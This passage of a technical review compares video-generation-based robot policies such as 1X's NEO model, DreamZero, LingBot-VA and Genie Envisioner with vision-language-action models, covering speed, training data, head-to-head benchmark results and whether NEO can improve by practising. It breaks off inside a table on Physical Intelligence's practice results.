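DreamGen's disadvantage is that somebody has to choose the tasks beforehand. If an owner asked for something nobody at the company had thought of, a DreamGen system would need new clips and another round of training, whereas 1X's January 2026 model needs 12 seconds. Jang and colleagues kept the video model off the robot because the best ones were too slow to run alongside a policy in real time, but 1X ran one and accepted the delay.

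1X adopted DreamGen's two-frame IDM and sliding window but dropped the separate policy. It also replaced DreamGen's general-purpose image encoder with one trained to estimate depth. DreamGen normally trained its IDM on the same recordings as its video model, while 1X used a separate, unfiltered set for its IDM. Du and colleagues had already noted that an IDM can learn from a separate, lower-quality dataset.

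### One network or two?

A system that predicts both later views *o′* and movements *a*, given the current view *o* and instruction *ℓ*, can split the job in two:

p(*o′*, *a* | *o*, *ℓ*) = p(*o′* | *o*, *ℓ*) · p(*a* | *o*, *o′*, *ℓ*)

The video generator handles the first factor, and the IDM handles the second. 1X describes only video frames as inputs to its IDM, so *ℓ* drops out of the second factor. This assumes that the video contains everything the instruction implies about the movement. That is reasonable for where the hand goes, but less so for how hard it squeezes, since "hold the orange gently" and "hold the orange firmly" could produce almost the same video.

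Ye and colleagues divided the problem in the same way but trained one network to do both jobs. Their model, DreamZero, adapts a 14-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1 to remove noise from the video and the movements together. Small added components read joint positions and encode and decode movements. Ye and colleagues believe that training on both at once keeps the movements better matched to the video. However, joint training did not remove the main weakness of the two-stage design. Most of DreamZero's failures came from errors in the predicted video, which the robot then acted out.

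Ant Group's LingBot-VA is a compromise that uses one set of weights for video and another for movements, with the two exchanging information at every layer. NVIDIA predicts in its overview of the field that this arrangement will become the most common. A single network, by contrast, has to use the same weights for pictures, which contain a lot of data, and for movements, which contain very little.

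A system can also represent movements as images, which a video model can already generate. *Action Images* (2026) describes a system that draws the arm's movements from several viewpoints, so it needs no separate movement component. NVIDIA's Cosmos Policy encodes movements as extra artificial frames inside the compressed video.

The two-stage pipeline 1X uses is typical of robot world models based on video generation, according to *Action Images*. Newer systems still use it. For example, *GreenWAM* (2026) describes GE-Act 2.0 as visual planning followed by inverse dynamics, though GreenWAM itself predicts video and movements jointly.

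Separating the two jobs should also make upgrades easier. If a better video model appears, 1X can keep its IDM, because the relation between NEO's joints and the camera picture stays the same. But 1X would still have to train the new model on human video and NEO recordings.

### Does the robot need a finished video?

An IDM does not need viewable video, so some systems derive the movements from the video model's compressed prediction, or from numbers inside its network, before any frames exist.

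*Genie Envisioner* (Liao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combines a two-billion-parameter video model with a movement network less than a tenth of its size. The video model was trained on 2,967 hours of teleoperated recordings from two-armed robots, with one camera on the head and one on each wrist. Each layer of the movement network reads the matching layer of the video model. When the robot acts, the video model runs only once to produce a rough, compressed prediction of the future, and the movement network runs five times to refine the movements.

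A graphics card on the robot takes 200 milliseconds to produce 54 movement targets, enough for 1.8 seconds of movement. That is 0.11 seconds of computing per second of movement, compared with 2.4 seconds for 1X's January 2026 model. 1X's video model is seven times as large, which explains part of the difference.

*Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) attributes the slowness of video-based policies to predicting video before acting, not to model size. It gives 0.3 to 1.2 seconds per batch of movements for systems that predict video first, and up to five seconds for the largest. Ye and colleagues' finding that their 14-billion-parameter network was hardly any faster when it generated only movements seems to contradict this. The delay probably depends on how often the large network runs. An unoptimised DreamZero needs 16 denoising steps whether or not it produces video, while Genie Envisioner runs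 its video model once.

Other systems use future observations only during training. According to NVIDIA's overview, Being-H0.7 trains with two branches. One compresses what happened next into a short code, and the other learns to produce the same code from the present alone. The robot runs only the second branch. Being-H0.7's training data included 200,000 hours of egocentric human video, more than 200 times as much as 1X used, and 15,000 hours of robot demonstrations.

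*WholeBodyWAM* (2026) applies a similar idea to a humanoid. Its model predicts compressed future images during training, but on the robot it runs on one graphics card and predicts only body motion and commands.

According to NVIDIA's overview, it is not yet clear that policies can do without predicted video at run time, because most of the evidence comes from simulation. Skipping the video also removes the chance to reject a bad one before the robot moves.

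### Planning once or correcting continually

DreamZero's network is the same size as 1X's video model, yet it makes a new plan about seven times a second. Ye and colleagues did this by changing the order in which the network generates video and by using much less computation for each plan.

DreamZero generates video in short chunks, each based on the ones before it, rather than refining a whole clip at once. A plan covers 1.6 seconds. After the robot carries out a chunk, the software replaces the predicted frames in the network's memory with what the cameras recorded, so errors don't build up as they do when a video model continues its own output. The memory could also help the robot keep track of an orange hidden under a lid, though Ye and colleagues did not test tasks that require remembering.

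A basic version of DreamZero took 5.7 seconds to compute each plan on one processor. Ye and colleagues reduced this in several ways:

- They split the runs with and without the text, which guide the video towards the request, between two processors. This cut the time per denoising step by 47%.
- They reused the network's previous output when the next one would be nearly the same, so 16 denoising steps became about four.
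- They compiled the software more efficiently and stored numbers with less precision.
- They retrained the network to produce finished movements in a single step, while the video is still mostly noise.

That last change needed special training, because a network trained only on video and movements with equal amounts of noise has not learned to produce clean movements from noisy video. Ye and colleagues therefore made the video much noisier during training, giving the noise on average seven times the weight of the real picture. The video is still very rough when the movements are ready, so the fastest version of DreamZero comes close to skipping video altogether.

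With all these changes, a plan takes 150 milliseconds on NVIDIA's GB200 chips, 38 times faster than the basic version. On the older H100, the published speed-ups make planning 9.6 times faster, at about 0.6 seconds per plan.

The robot keeps moving while the network computes. If it switches to each new plan immediately, it can react to a nudged lunch box in roughly 0.15 to 0.3 seconds, compared with 12 to 29 seconds for NEO under the January system. 1X could adopt some of these methods, but it already uses several processors, so it would not get the full 38-fold speedup. It would also have to retrain its model to generate video in chunks.

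Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control*, report a control speed of 225 Hz for LingBot-VA 2.0, which sounds about 30 times faster than DreamZero's 7 Hz. The two figures measure different things. LingBot-VA 2.0 takes 142 milliseconds to compute a chunk of 32 movement targets, and

32 / 0.142 ≈ 225

targets per second. Its number of plans per second is 1 / 0.142, or about seven, the same as DreamZero's.

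LingBot-VA 2.0 avoids pauses by planning one chunk ahead. While the robot reaches for the orange, the model predicts what the scene will look like at the end of the reach and plans the grasp from that prediction. When the reach is over, the real camera image replaces the predicted one. If somebody moves the orange during the reach, the robot reacts a little late, because the model has already planned the grasp and can only correct the chunk after it.

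A separate vision-language model runs about twice a second, divides long tasks into smaller ones and decides when each is finished. 1X describes no such planner for the January 2026 model. To pack a whole lunch, that model would need a planner or an owner giving instructions every few seconds.

The humanoid in *WholeBodyWAM* replans less often, roughly once a second. It carries out 32 movement steps at 30 per second before looking again.

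### Adapting a video model or training a new one

Du and colleagues had to train UniPi's video models themselves because no suitable open model existed. NVIDIA's overview estimates that this took about 167 billion trillion arithmetic operations, more than most robotics laboratories could carry out. Adapting Wan to make DreamZero took about nine billion trillion. The availability of strong open video models therefore largely explains why an idea from 2023 became common only in 2025 and 2026.

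Adaptation may still need a lot of robot data. Liao and colleagues tried to teach a robot to put a red cylinder into a paper cup from 305 demonstrations. The robot almost never succeeded when they started from LTX-Video, a general video model. It succeeded 81% of the time when they first trained that model on their 2,967 hours of robot recordings, and further training on video of the task raised this to 89%. 1X used only 70 hours of NEO recordings for its video model. Its larger model, its human video and its separately trained IDM may each have reduced the robot data it needed, but no published experiment separates their effects.

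The first LingBot-VA adapted a five-billion-parameter Wan model with 16,000 hours of robot data. For version 2.0, Zhang and colleagues trained a new model from scratch. They gave two main reasons:

- Ordinary video models compress pictures in a way that preserves appearance, such as the texture of a tablecloth, but not necessarily what matters for handling objects.
- These models also use later frames to refine earlier ones, which a robot cannot do because the later frames have not happened yet. Retraining a model to work forwards in time, with limited robot data, may erase some of what it learned from the web.

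The new model contains 13 billion parameters for video but uses only 1.9 billion at a time. In each layer, a small selector sends each piece of the video to only eight of 128 specialised sub-networks. During training, the model also has to predict up to three chunks beyond the next one, because consecutive chunks look so alike that it could otherwise score well by copying the current picture.

Zhang and colleagues tested the new compression method on its own in a smaller model, where it raised average success on 50 simulated tasks from 78.0% with Wan's method to 86.6%. The benefit of training everything from scratch is less clear. The complete system scored 93.6% in a similar simulated test, compared with 92.2% for the first LingBot-VA, but the two systems also differed in data and design.

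### Learning from people without recording their movements

1X's video model learns from human video by predicting pictures, which requires no record of how the people moved. Some other systems infer a substitute for that record. LingBot-VA 2.0 does this with two networks. One compares successive moments of a video and describes the change in a short code. The other reconstructs the later moment from the earlier one and the code. Because the code is too small to hold a whole picture, it has to represent what changed, such as a hand closing. Engineers can later connect these codes to a robot's real commands.

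DreamDojo applies the same general idea to 44,000 hours of human video, nearly 50 times as much as 1X used. The resulting world model predicts what will happen after a given movement, so it resembles 1X's 2024 and 2025 models more than the January 2026 one.

LingBot-VA 2.0 also trains on thousands of hours of first-person video with known hand positions. Its robots have grippers instead of fingers, so the software treats a person's thumb as one jaw and the four fingers as the other, and uses the distance between them as the gripper's opening. This teaches the robot when to grasp but discards what the individual fingers do. 1X's approach keeps that detail in the video, where a robot with humanlike hands could use it.

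### The systems compared

The table covers systems that choose a robot's movements, so it leaves out DreamDojo. The human video is in addition to whatever web video the original video model trained on.

| System | Model size | Human video | Robot data | Computing time | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniPi (2023) | Two video models of 1.7 billion, plus a small IDM | None in the control tests | 200,000 simulated clips | Up to a minute per video | Simulated arm |
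| DreamGen (2025) | Wan 2.1, plus an IDM and a separate policy | None | 2,884 recordings for the new-behaviour tests | About 20 processor-minutes per clip, in advance | GR1 humanoid; other tests used robot arms |
| Genie Envisioner (2025) | 2 billion, plus 160 million for movements | None | 2,967 hours | 0.2 s for 1.8 s of movement | Two-armed AgiBot G1, Franka and Agilex |
| January 2026 model | 14 billion, plus an IDM | 900 hours | 70 hours for video, 400 for the IDM | 12 s for 5 s of movement | NEO humanoid |
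| DreamZero (2026) | 14 billion | None in main training | About 500 hours for the AgiBot version | 0.15 s for 1.6 s of movement | Two-armed AgiBot G1; single Franka arm |
| LingBot-VA 2.0 (2026) | 13 billion for video (1.9 billion active), 0.6 billion for movements | Thousands of hours | Thousands of hours | 0.14 s for 32 movement targets | Two-armed robots |

The computing times come from very different hardware. Genie Envisioner's time is for one graphics card on the robot, while DreamZero's requires data-centre chips. The hours of data aren't equivalent either, because DreamZero's recordings average 4.4 minutes and contain about 42 small tasks each, while 1X's 70 hours are almost entirely single pick-and-place tasks.

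GreenWAM, from October 2026, combines several of these approaches. Its developers adapted one model to 20 families of robots and use it both to predict the results of movements and to choose them. They also compressed it into a version that generates in a single step for real-time control, and tested the system on a real humanoid.

### What was new in 1X's design?

Most of the January 2026 model's main design choices were already common. UniPi generated a video from a picture and an instruction, extracted the movements and executed them open-loop. DreamGen adapted an existing video model to a humanoid and obtained new behaviours from pick-and-place recordings. Ye and colleagues also cite several systems from 2023 and 2024 that extracted movements from generated video at run time, some with an IDM and others by tracking how points in the picture moved from frame to frame.

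1X added a stage of training on egocentric human video between web video and robot video, which neither UniPi nor DreamGen had. It also gave the IDM a depth network and its own, much broader set of recordings. Finally, it had a real humanoid follow complete generated videos as requests came in. By contrast, UniPi ran its movements only in simulation, DreamGen used its videos only for training, and Genie Envisioner did not finish generating its videos.

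By late 2026, the faster systems had moved away from generating a complete video before the robot moves. Generating the video first does have one advantage for a robot in a private home, because the plan can be checked before NEO acts on it. Du and colleagues argued in 2023 that people can easily check a plan presented as video. In principle, a person or a program could see NEO reach across a hot stove in the video and stop the robot before it does so. So far, 1X has described using the videos to reject impossible movements and to pick the most promising attempt, but not to screen for dangerous ones.

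## Does predicting video beat mapping images and words straight to actions?

1X presents the January 2026 model as an alternative to VLAs, but it hasn't published a test against one. Other groups have compared the two kinds of policy, with conflicting results. On real robots, NVIDIA's DreamZero made more than twice as much progress on unfamiliar tasks as the best VLA. But *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports simulated tests in which a small VLA beat a larger video-based policy by 22 percentage points.

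### The argument for video

The case for video starts from a supposed gap in what VLAs learn. Ye and colleagues illustrate it with two requests. A VLA can "move coke can to Taylor Swift" because it learned to recognise the singer's picture from images and text, and to move cans from robot data. But if its robot data contains nothing like untying a shoelace, it will fail at that task, however well it recognises shoelaces. 1X adds that developers often need extra training objectives to get VLAs to reason about space, and gives Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5 as an example.

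This premise is about what a VLA knows before it trains on robot data, and it leaves open whether a VLA can learn motion from other sources. Zheng and colleagues' VLA improved greatly after training on 20,000 hours of human video, although it needed estimates of the people's hand movements. 1X's video model doesn't need those estimates.

The next premise is that video models already contain the missing knowledge. Many clips show somebody doing something on purpose, and their captions connect words to the motion. Eric Jang has said that 1X bet on video models because they learn from data fairly similar to what a robot needs to learn, and because they are "magical objects", meaning tools that generalise much better than one would expect.

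A robot given a prediction of what should happen next should need relatively little data to learn which movements bring it about. Pai, Achenbach and colleagues (2025) tested this in *mimic-video*, using a policy that converts a video model's internal numbers into movements. When they supplied numbers from real recordings of the future instead of predicted ones, the robot succeeded almost every time, even when the video model had not been adapted to robots. Most of the difficulty therefore lay in predicting the future, which web video might help with.

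1X, like Ye and colleagues, concludes from these premises that a video-based policy should need less robot data and cope better with new tasks. NVIDIA's overview is more cautious, describing the main claims as "hypotheses, not conclusions" because they lack clean matched comparisons. It adds that a strong video model often reduces the robot data needed but requires more computing.

### The argument for VLAs

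VLAs are usually faster. In NVIDIA's overview, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 takes about 190 milliseconds per batch of movements, while two common kinds of video-based policy take 590 to 800 milliseconds. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that some VLAs run at more than 20 Hz on consumer graphics cards, while DreamZero needs two GB200 chips to reach 7 Hz.

This advantage is shrinking, at least against policies that don't generate a full video. *ResWAM* (2026) describes a video-based policy that takes 92 milliseconds and uses less computation per decision than π0.5. The same paper reports about 4.5 seconds for the first LingBot-VA. Slowness is therefore a strong objection to 1X's method of finishing a video before the robot moves, but a weaker one to building a policy on a video model.

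Training a VLA on robot data also takes less computation, because a few images and a sentence contain much less data than a video. NVIDIA's overview estimates that adapting one typical VLA to a large robot dataset took 0.3 to 0.8 billion trillion operations, less than a tenth of its estimate for DreamZero.

VLA developers have also reduced the gap that 1X describes. Training a vision-language model to output movements can overwrite some of what it learned about images and language. Physical Intelligence and others now encode movements as tokens, much like words, and keep training the model on images and text alongside the robot data. On the RoboArena leaderboard in April 2026, Physical Intelligence's original π0 scored 1475, a version that used such tokens scored 1592, and π0.5 scored 1622. The company has also trained VLAs to do particular tasks in unfamiliar places by collecting demonstrations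 in hundreds of environments. It did this without a video model, though collecting so many demonstrations is expensive.

### Gemini Robotics 2.5

Google DeepMind offers the most recent evidence that VLAs can handle difficult contact. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, introduced the model in November as the company's most capable VLA. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a Chinese technology report, gives its success rates on three contact-heavy tasks:

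| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Close the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Take a mug off a hook and put it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan with a brush | 0% | 52% |

The company tested more than 200 tasks. Depending on the type of task, success rates rose by 30% to 100% compared with the earlier model, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster.

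Google DeepMind also ran a trial with Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik on working car production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid called Apollo 2 took metal brackets from bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them in the matching containers, succeeding 96% of the time. A second model, Gemini Robotics ER, tracked the overall job while the VLA controlled the arms and hands.

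凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), another Chinese news report, notes that the company did not disclose the number or length of the trials, so nobody can tell how precise the 96% is. If the figure applies to each part separately and errors are independent, the robot would handle 20 parts in a row without a mistake only about 44% of the time (0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.44).

The trial is also weak evidence on whether a VLA would suit NEO better than a video model. A factory robot that sorts brackets repeats one known task, which its developers can prepare for, while 1X tested NEO mostly on tasks missing from its robot data. No video-based policy was tested on the bracket task, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 has no published results on 1X's eight tasks. LingBot-VA 2.0, a video-based policy, also has a separate model that keeps track of long tasks, so this division of labour is not unique to VLAs.

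### Head-to-head tests

The table gives the main results from tests in which both kinds of policy attempted the same tasks. "Progress" includes partial credit. For Ye and colleagues, it shows the best VLA they tested, and for Pai and colleagues, the VLA they built to closely match their own policy.

| Test | Video-based policy | VLA | Was the robot data matched? | Video model and VLM sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
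| Ye and colleagues: 10 familiar tasks, real two-armed robot | 62.2% progress | 27.4% progress | No, the VLA had thousands of hours more | Video model much larger |
| Same robot, 10 unfamiliar tasks | 39.5% progress | 16.3% progress | No, as above | Video model much larger |
| Real single arm, 20 unfamiliar tasks | 22.5% success | 12.5% success | No, the VLA had extra data | Video model much larger |
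| Pai and colleagues: 4 simulated tasks (SIMPLER) | 46.9% success | 35.4% success | Yes | 2 billion and 3 billion |
| Simulated LIBERO tasks | 93.9% success | 85.9% success | Yes | 2 billion and 3 billion |
| Yu and colleagues: altered LIBERO tasks (LIBERO-Plus) | 55.3% success | 77.0% success | Yes | 5 billion and 2 billion |

### Real robots and unfamiliar tasks

Ye and colleagues' tests are the most relevant to 1X because they used real robots in places and with objects that were new to the policies. The unfamiliar tasks included ironing, untying shoelaces and taking a hat off a mannequin. On the two-armed robot, each policy made 80 attempts at familiar tasks and 80 at unfamiliar ones.

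DreamZero beat two VLAs, NVIDIA's own GR00T N1.6 and π0.5. All the policies trained on the same 500 hours of recordings from that robot, but the best VLAs had already trained on thousands of hours from other robots, which should have given them an advantage. Versions of the VLAs without that earlier training made almost no progress, even on familiar tasks.

The pretrained VLAs often reached for an object and tried to grasp it regardless of the instruction, so some of their partial credit came from this tendency. If NEO had the same tendency, it would lift the shirt when asked to iron it.

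DreamZero's size does not fully explain its lead. Ye and colleagues built VLAs of 5 and 14 billion parameters to match two versions of DreamZero, then trained all four on the same varied data. On simple pick-and-place tasks, both VLAs scored 0%, while the two versions of DreamZero scored 21% and 50%. Robots running the large VLAs often hovered near an object without touching it.

A score of zero could mean that VLAs learn poorly from varied recordings, or that this training method was bad. To get the right sizes, Ye and colleagues kept only the first half of the layers of larger vision-language models, which may have hurt their performance. They also matched the number of training steps and the examples per step, but not the total computation. A video-based policy processes a sequence roughly ten times as long, so each of DreamZero's training steps probably took much more computation.

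The single-arm percentages come from only 40 attempts per policy, two at each of the 20 unfamiliar tasks. DreamZero completed nine, GR00T five and π0.5 three, so DreamZero's lead of four over GR00T could easily be luck.

The best independent evidence for a video-based policy comes from RoboArena's double-blind comparisons. In April 2026, DreamZero scored 1750 there, 128 points more than π0.5. On the usual scale for such ratings, DreamZero would win about 68% of direct comparisons with π0.5. The version of DreamZero on the leaderboard had trained on just one robot dataset. However, the comparison is between two finished systems of very different sizes.

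The advantage shrank when the policies were trained heavily on one task. Ye and colleagues trained them further on 33 hours of shirt folding, 12 hours of packing fruit and 40 hours of clearing tables. In ten attempts at each task, DreamZero did much better than the VLAs at packing fruit but about as well as they did at the other two. A company that wants a robot to do a short, fixed list of chores may therefore gain little from a video model. 1X promises a robot that can respond to any request, and Ye and colleagues found a larger advantage for DreamZero in that setting.

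### Closer matches in simulation

Pai and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of video pretraining. They connected the same kind of movement decoder to either a video model or a vision-language model, then trained both systems on the same robot data. Neither system had earlier robot training. On LIBERO, a set of simulated table-top tasks, the video-based system needed a tenth of the demonstrations to match the other system's best score. With one demonstration per task, it succeeded 77% of the time.

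The smaller SIMPLER test is weaker evidence. Both policies' scores on each task are multiples of 1/24, which suggests 24 attempts per task. The video-based policy would then have succeeded in 45 of 96 attempts and the VLA in 34. If the policies were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. The VLA also did better on one of the four tasks, stacking blocks.

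An earlier policy with additional robot data scored 96.9% on LIBERO, ahead of both. Pai and colleagues' result supports 1X's claim that video pretraining can reduce the need for robot data, but it doesn't show that a video model beats a VLA trained on plenty of robot data. Their tests on real robots don't show this either, because the competing policy was not a VLA.

Pai and colleagues' policy also did best on average when it barely generated any video. The video network ran once on pure noise, and the decoder worked from its internal activations. They suggest that fully generated video contains faults absent from the real recordings the decoder trained on. 1X's IDM faces the same mismatch, since it trains on real recordings and then works from generated video. So even a clear win for Pai's system would be stronger evidence for using a video model than for 1X's decision to generate the video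 in full.

Yu and colleagues argue that most comparisons mix up three choices: which pretrained model to start from, whether to train it to predict the future, and whether to keep making predictions when the robot acts. They varied these choices in simulation, using policies with no earlier robot training. They tested the policies on LIBERO-Plus, which repeats the LIBERO tasks with changes to features such as camera position, lighting or wording. Each policy made one attempt at each of the same 1,506 altered tasks.

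| Starting model | No training on the future | Trained to generate the future | Trained to predict a summary of the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2, a video generator | 45.6% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Ovis-U1, an image generator | 61.4% | 65.3% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3.5, a vision-language model | 77.0% | Not applicable | 81.1% |

The last column shows results when the network uses the current picture to predict a compressed numerical summary of what the camera will see later. The part of the network that makes this prediction is discarded after training, so it doesn't slow the robot down. The figures for Wan and Ovis-U1 are the best results from several kinds of summary.

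Training to predict the future helped all three models, which supports the idea behind video-based policies. But predicting a summary of the future worked better than generating pictures of it, and the vision-language model did best. A VLA can therefore gain some of the claimed benefit of video without generating it.

The three policies Yu and colleagues compared also differed in size and in how they connected pictures to movements, so the results don't prove that vision-language models are the better starting point. On RoboTwin, a set of two-armed tasks, a policy built on another image generator scored 93.1%, the one built on Wan 91.4%, and the one built on Qwen 89.8%.

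The conflict with NVIDIA's results is smaller than it looks. LIBERO-Plus changes how a familiar task looks or how the request is worded but does not require a new motion, such as untying a shoelace, and a policy can handle one of these challenges well and the other badly. Success rates may also hide differences in behaviour. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) found in simulation that video-based policies often made more progress with the target object and disturbed other objects less, but it could not show that predicting the future was the cause.

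### Systems that combine the two

Physical Intelligence's π0.7 is a VLA that uses a world model to generate pictures of subgoals. If an owner asked for a packed lunch, such a system could generate a picture of the orange in the box, then choose movements that lead from the current view to that picture. According to NVIDIA's overview, these pictures helped π0.7 follow complicated instructions and made training faster. The robot needs only an occasional picture, so the method avoids much of the computation needed to generate video.

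Developers have also combined the two approaches by starting with video prediction. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes UniWAM, which adds a reasoning component to a video generator and a movement predictor.

A world model can also choose among movements that a VLA proposes. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a VLA proposed eight sets of movements and a world model picked the most promising. This raised success from 65% to 77% on 16 trained tasks, and from 25% to 49% on new variants of familiar objects. When the objects or motions were unfamiliar, success stayed near zero because none of the VLA's proposals was good. 1X's choice among eight videos is also limited by the quality of the proposals, but these come from its video model, and 1X hopes they will be better than a VLA's for new motions.

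General-purpose language models may take over the planning. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best at controlling a simulated Unitree G1, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes. With so few episodes, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 70%. The test covered only general-purpose language models, so it doesn't show whether a VLA or a video-based policy would do better.

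Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* reports that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but do much better when they supervise a pretrained controller. This doesn't show that robots can do without policies trained to control movement. For NEO, a language model could break "pack a lunch" into short requests and check the results, while a VLA or a video-based policy moves the arms.

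These combinations make it less useful to ask which family is better. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) found that the best way to add future prediction to a VLA depends on how long the task is, how much the scene's appearance changes and how many demonstrations there are.

### What a fair test would hold constant

1X could usefully compare its January 2026 model with a VLA on NEO. The VLA would need to be about as large and train on the same robot recordings, including the 400 hours that 1X used only for the IDM, as well as the same 900 hours of human video. A standard VLA can't learn directly from that video, because it contains no record of the people's movements, but it could learn to predict summaries of later frames, as Yu and colleagues' policies did. Without this step, better results from 1X's model might only show that more human video helps.

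The pretrained models would be harder to match. Developers train video generators and vision-language models on different data, often with very different amounts of computing. 1X could at least report those differences and test more than one model of each kind. *VLANeXt Family* (2026) describes replacing the vision-language model with a video generator, but the new version also trains on video prediction, so the swap changes two things. Testing each model with and without training on video prediction would separate the two effects.

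Both policies should run on the same hardware, and the comparison should count the time the robot spends waiting for each one. 1X should also test the VLA in two ways: once with new camera images as often as it can process them, and once open-loop, executing five seconds of movement without new images. If the VLA won only when it could correct its movements, that would be stronger evidence against open-loop control than against video prediction. Testing a version of 1X's model that stops before finishing the video would show whether the complete video is worth the wait.

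Somebody outside 1X should choose the tasks, which should include both familiar chores and new motions, and the people who judge the attempts should not know which policy is running. Eight tasks with 30 attempts at each, as in 1X's January test, would be enough to give about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 13 percentage points in average success. If resetting the scene takes a minute, testing 1X's model would take about five hours of robot time.

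## Can NEO teach itself from its own experience?

1X claimed in the title of its January press release that NEO was "Starting to Learn On Its Own". The company promised a loop in which NEO attempts a task, a person or program judges the attempt, the recording becomes training data, and the next version of the model does better. 1X has not yet published results from any round of this loop.

In the January tests, NEO ironed a shirt without robot examples of ironing. It used what its model had learned in earlier training, and the attempt did not change the model. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of humanoids that improve after deployment, counts an update only if it comes from experience, lasts, and involves some exploration or change that the robot itself starts. By that definition, NEO's first attempt at ironing could supply material for learning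 but was not yet learning. The survey found that most humanoid systems do not update after they leave the laboratory.

### What a round of practice needs

NEO's two models could learn from different recordings. The IDM can train on any attempt, even one where NEO drops the orange, but the video model has to learn what a completed task looks like, so it mainly needs successful attempts.

If NEO succeeds at a task 10% of the time, a thousand attempts will yield about 100 successes. At the January speed of 17 seconds per attempt, plus a minute to reset the scene, one robot could make those attempts in about 21 hours. At a 1% success rate, the same number of attempts would yield about ten. If NEO always fails at a task, such as pouring cereal, practice gives the video model no successes to copy, so a human operator might first have to demonstrate it.

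The successes will also come disproportionately from easy situations. Suppose the orange is close to NEO's hand in 500 of the attempts and far away in the other 500, and NEO succeeds in 18% of the close attempts and 2% of the far ones. Then 90 of the 100 successes will be close attempts. A model trained on them may get better mainly at the easy version of the task.

Somebody or something also has to pick out the successes, and small errors matter a great deal when successes are rare. If *p* is the success rate and *f* is the share of failures that the judge wrongly accepts, then the share of false successes in the training set is

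*f*(1 − *p*) / (*p* + *f*(1 − *p*))

This assumes that the judge accepts every real success. With *f* at 10%, a thousand attempts give:

| NEO's success rate | True successes | False successes | Share of the set that is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 50 | 9% |
| 10% | 100 | 90 | 47% |
| 1% | 10 | 99 | 91% |

At a 10% success rate, a judge that catches nine out of ten failures still produces a training set in which almost half the examples are failures. To keep failures to a tenth of the set, the judge could accept only about 1.2% of failed attempts. The failures it accepted would probably be near misses, such as a hand that closes beside the tissue, and training on those could teach the video model to generate more of them.

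1X could use its 2025 model, which it described as an "evaluation engine" for predicting how tasks turn out, to judge whether NEO's attempts succeeded. If that model accepted 70% of successes and 30% of failures, then 100 successes and 900 failures would produce a training set with 70 true successes and 270 false ones. Judging a finished attempt should be easier than predicting one, because the recording shows whether the tissue came out of the box. 1X has not published the accuracy of any judge on recordings of NEO's completed attempts. Human reviewers could judge them instead, but then the amount of practice would depend on how many recordings they could watch.

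### Failing safely and starting again

A 10% success rate also means 900 failures in 1,000 attempts. Most of them will do no harm if NEO is trying to grab a bag of chips, but failures could injure someone if it is practising with a hot iron or brushing a person's hair. NEO's yielding limbs soften a collision, but a dropped hot iron would still be dangerous. The tasks that most need practice are also the ones at which NEO fails most often.

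Every attempt also changes the scene. A tissue box is unusually convenient because pulling out one tissue usually brings up the next. A sliding door, however, stays open until somebody closes it, and spilled cereal has to go back in the box or into the bin. NEO could practise by alternately opening and closing the door, but only if it could do both fairly reliably. Otherwise a person has to reset the scene, so the robot's practice again takes up human time.

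The new model can be dangerous even if the practice was safe. Training on a hundred successful pours might make NEO worse at letting go of a hot pan. Nguyen and colleagues propose that a robot should adopt an update only after a world model has checked it, with people overseeing the process. In their review, they found that existing systems do not explicitly prevent an update from removing a safety-critical ability, and they found no benchmark designed for humanoids that keep changing. They suggest measuring how fast a robot adapts, how much it forgets, how badly it performs during the change and how often safety gets worse.

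In 2025, 1X proposed re-testing on saved scenes. This could be part of such a check if the company's world model got better at simulating unfamiliar objects.

### What 1X has shown

1X has published evidence that NEO could take the first step in teaching itself. NEO had some success at five tasks that its robot recordings did not cover, so it could in principle collect successful examples of them without an operator. If choosing the best of eight videos helped as much as it did on the tissue task, a thousand attempts would yield 450 successes instead of 300, but NEO would have to generate eight times as many videos.

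1X's 2025 finding about failure data suggests that recordings of autonomous attempts contain useful information, but in that experiment the company did not use the recordings to make a robot better at a task.

The missing evidence is a comparison of NEO's performance before and after it trains on its own attempts. 1X would need about 200 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in success rate from 10% to 20%. Results from other robots show that a round of practice can make performance worse, although 1X wrote in its technical post that with learning driven by experience, "NEO can only improve from here".

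### A robot that improved by practising

Physical Intelligence has published some of the best evidence that practice works on real robots. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a VLA to fold laundry, assemble cardboard boxes and make espresso. The model first learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then from further demonstrations of each task, and then the robot practised. People labelled each attempt a success or a failure, and in some attempts an expert operator took over to correct a mistake.

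The group did not simply keep the successes and discard the rest. It trained a second network, called a value function, to estimate how many steps remained before the task was complete, with a large penalty for attempts that failed. The software could then score any stretch of movement by its advantage, which is roughly

advantage = estimated steps remaining before − estimated steps remaining after − steps taken

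Suppose 40 steps remain when the robot reaches for a shirt. If ten steps later it has a good grip and 20 remain, the advantage is 40 − 20 − 10 = 10. If it has instead crumpled the shirt and 45 remain, the advantage is 40 − 45 − 10 = −15.

During training, the software labeled movements that scored above a threshold "Advantage: positive" and the others "Advantage: negative". It always labeled the operator's corrections positive. The policy learned from both good and bad movements, and could then be prompted to produce good ones. A failed attempt might include an excellent grasp, which would be lost if the software simply filtered out failures. Two established training methods had much lower throughput (successful completions per hour) on the same data.

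The group followed two tasks over two rounds of practice:

| Task | Attempts in each round | Result |
|---|---|---|
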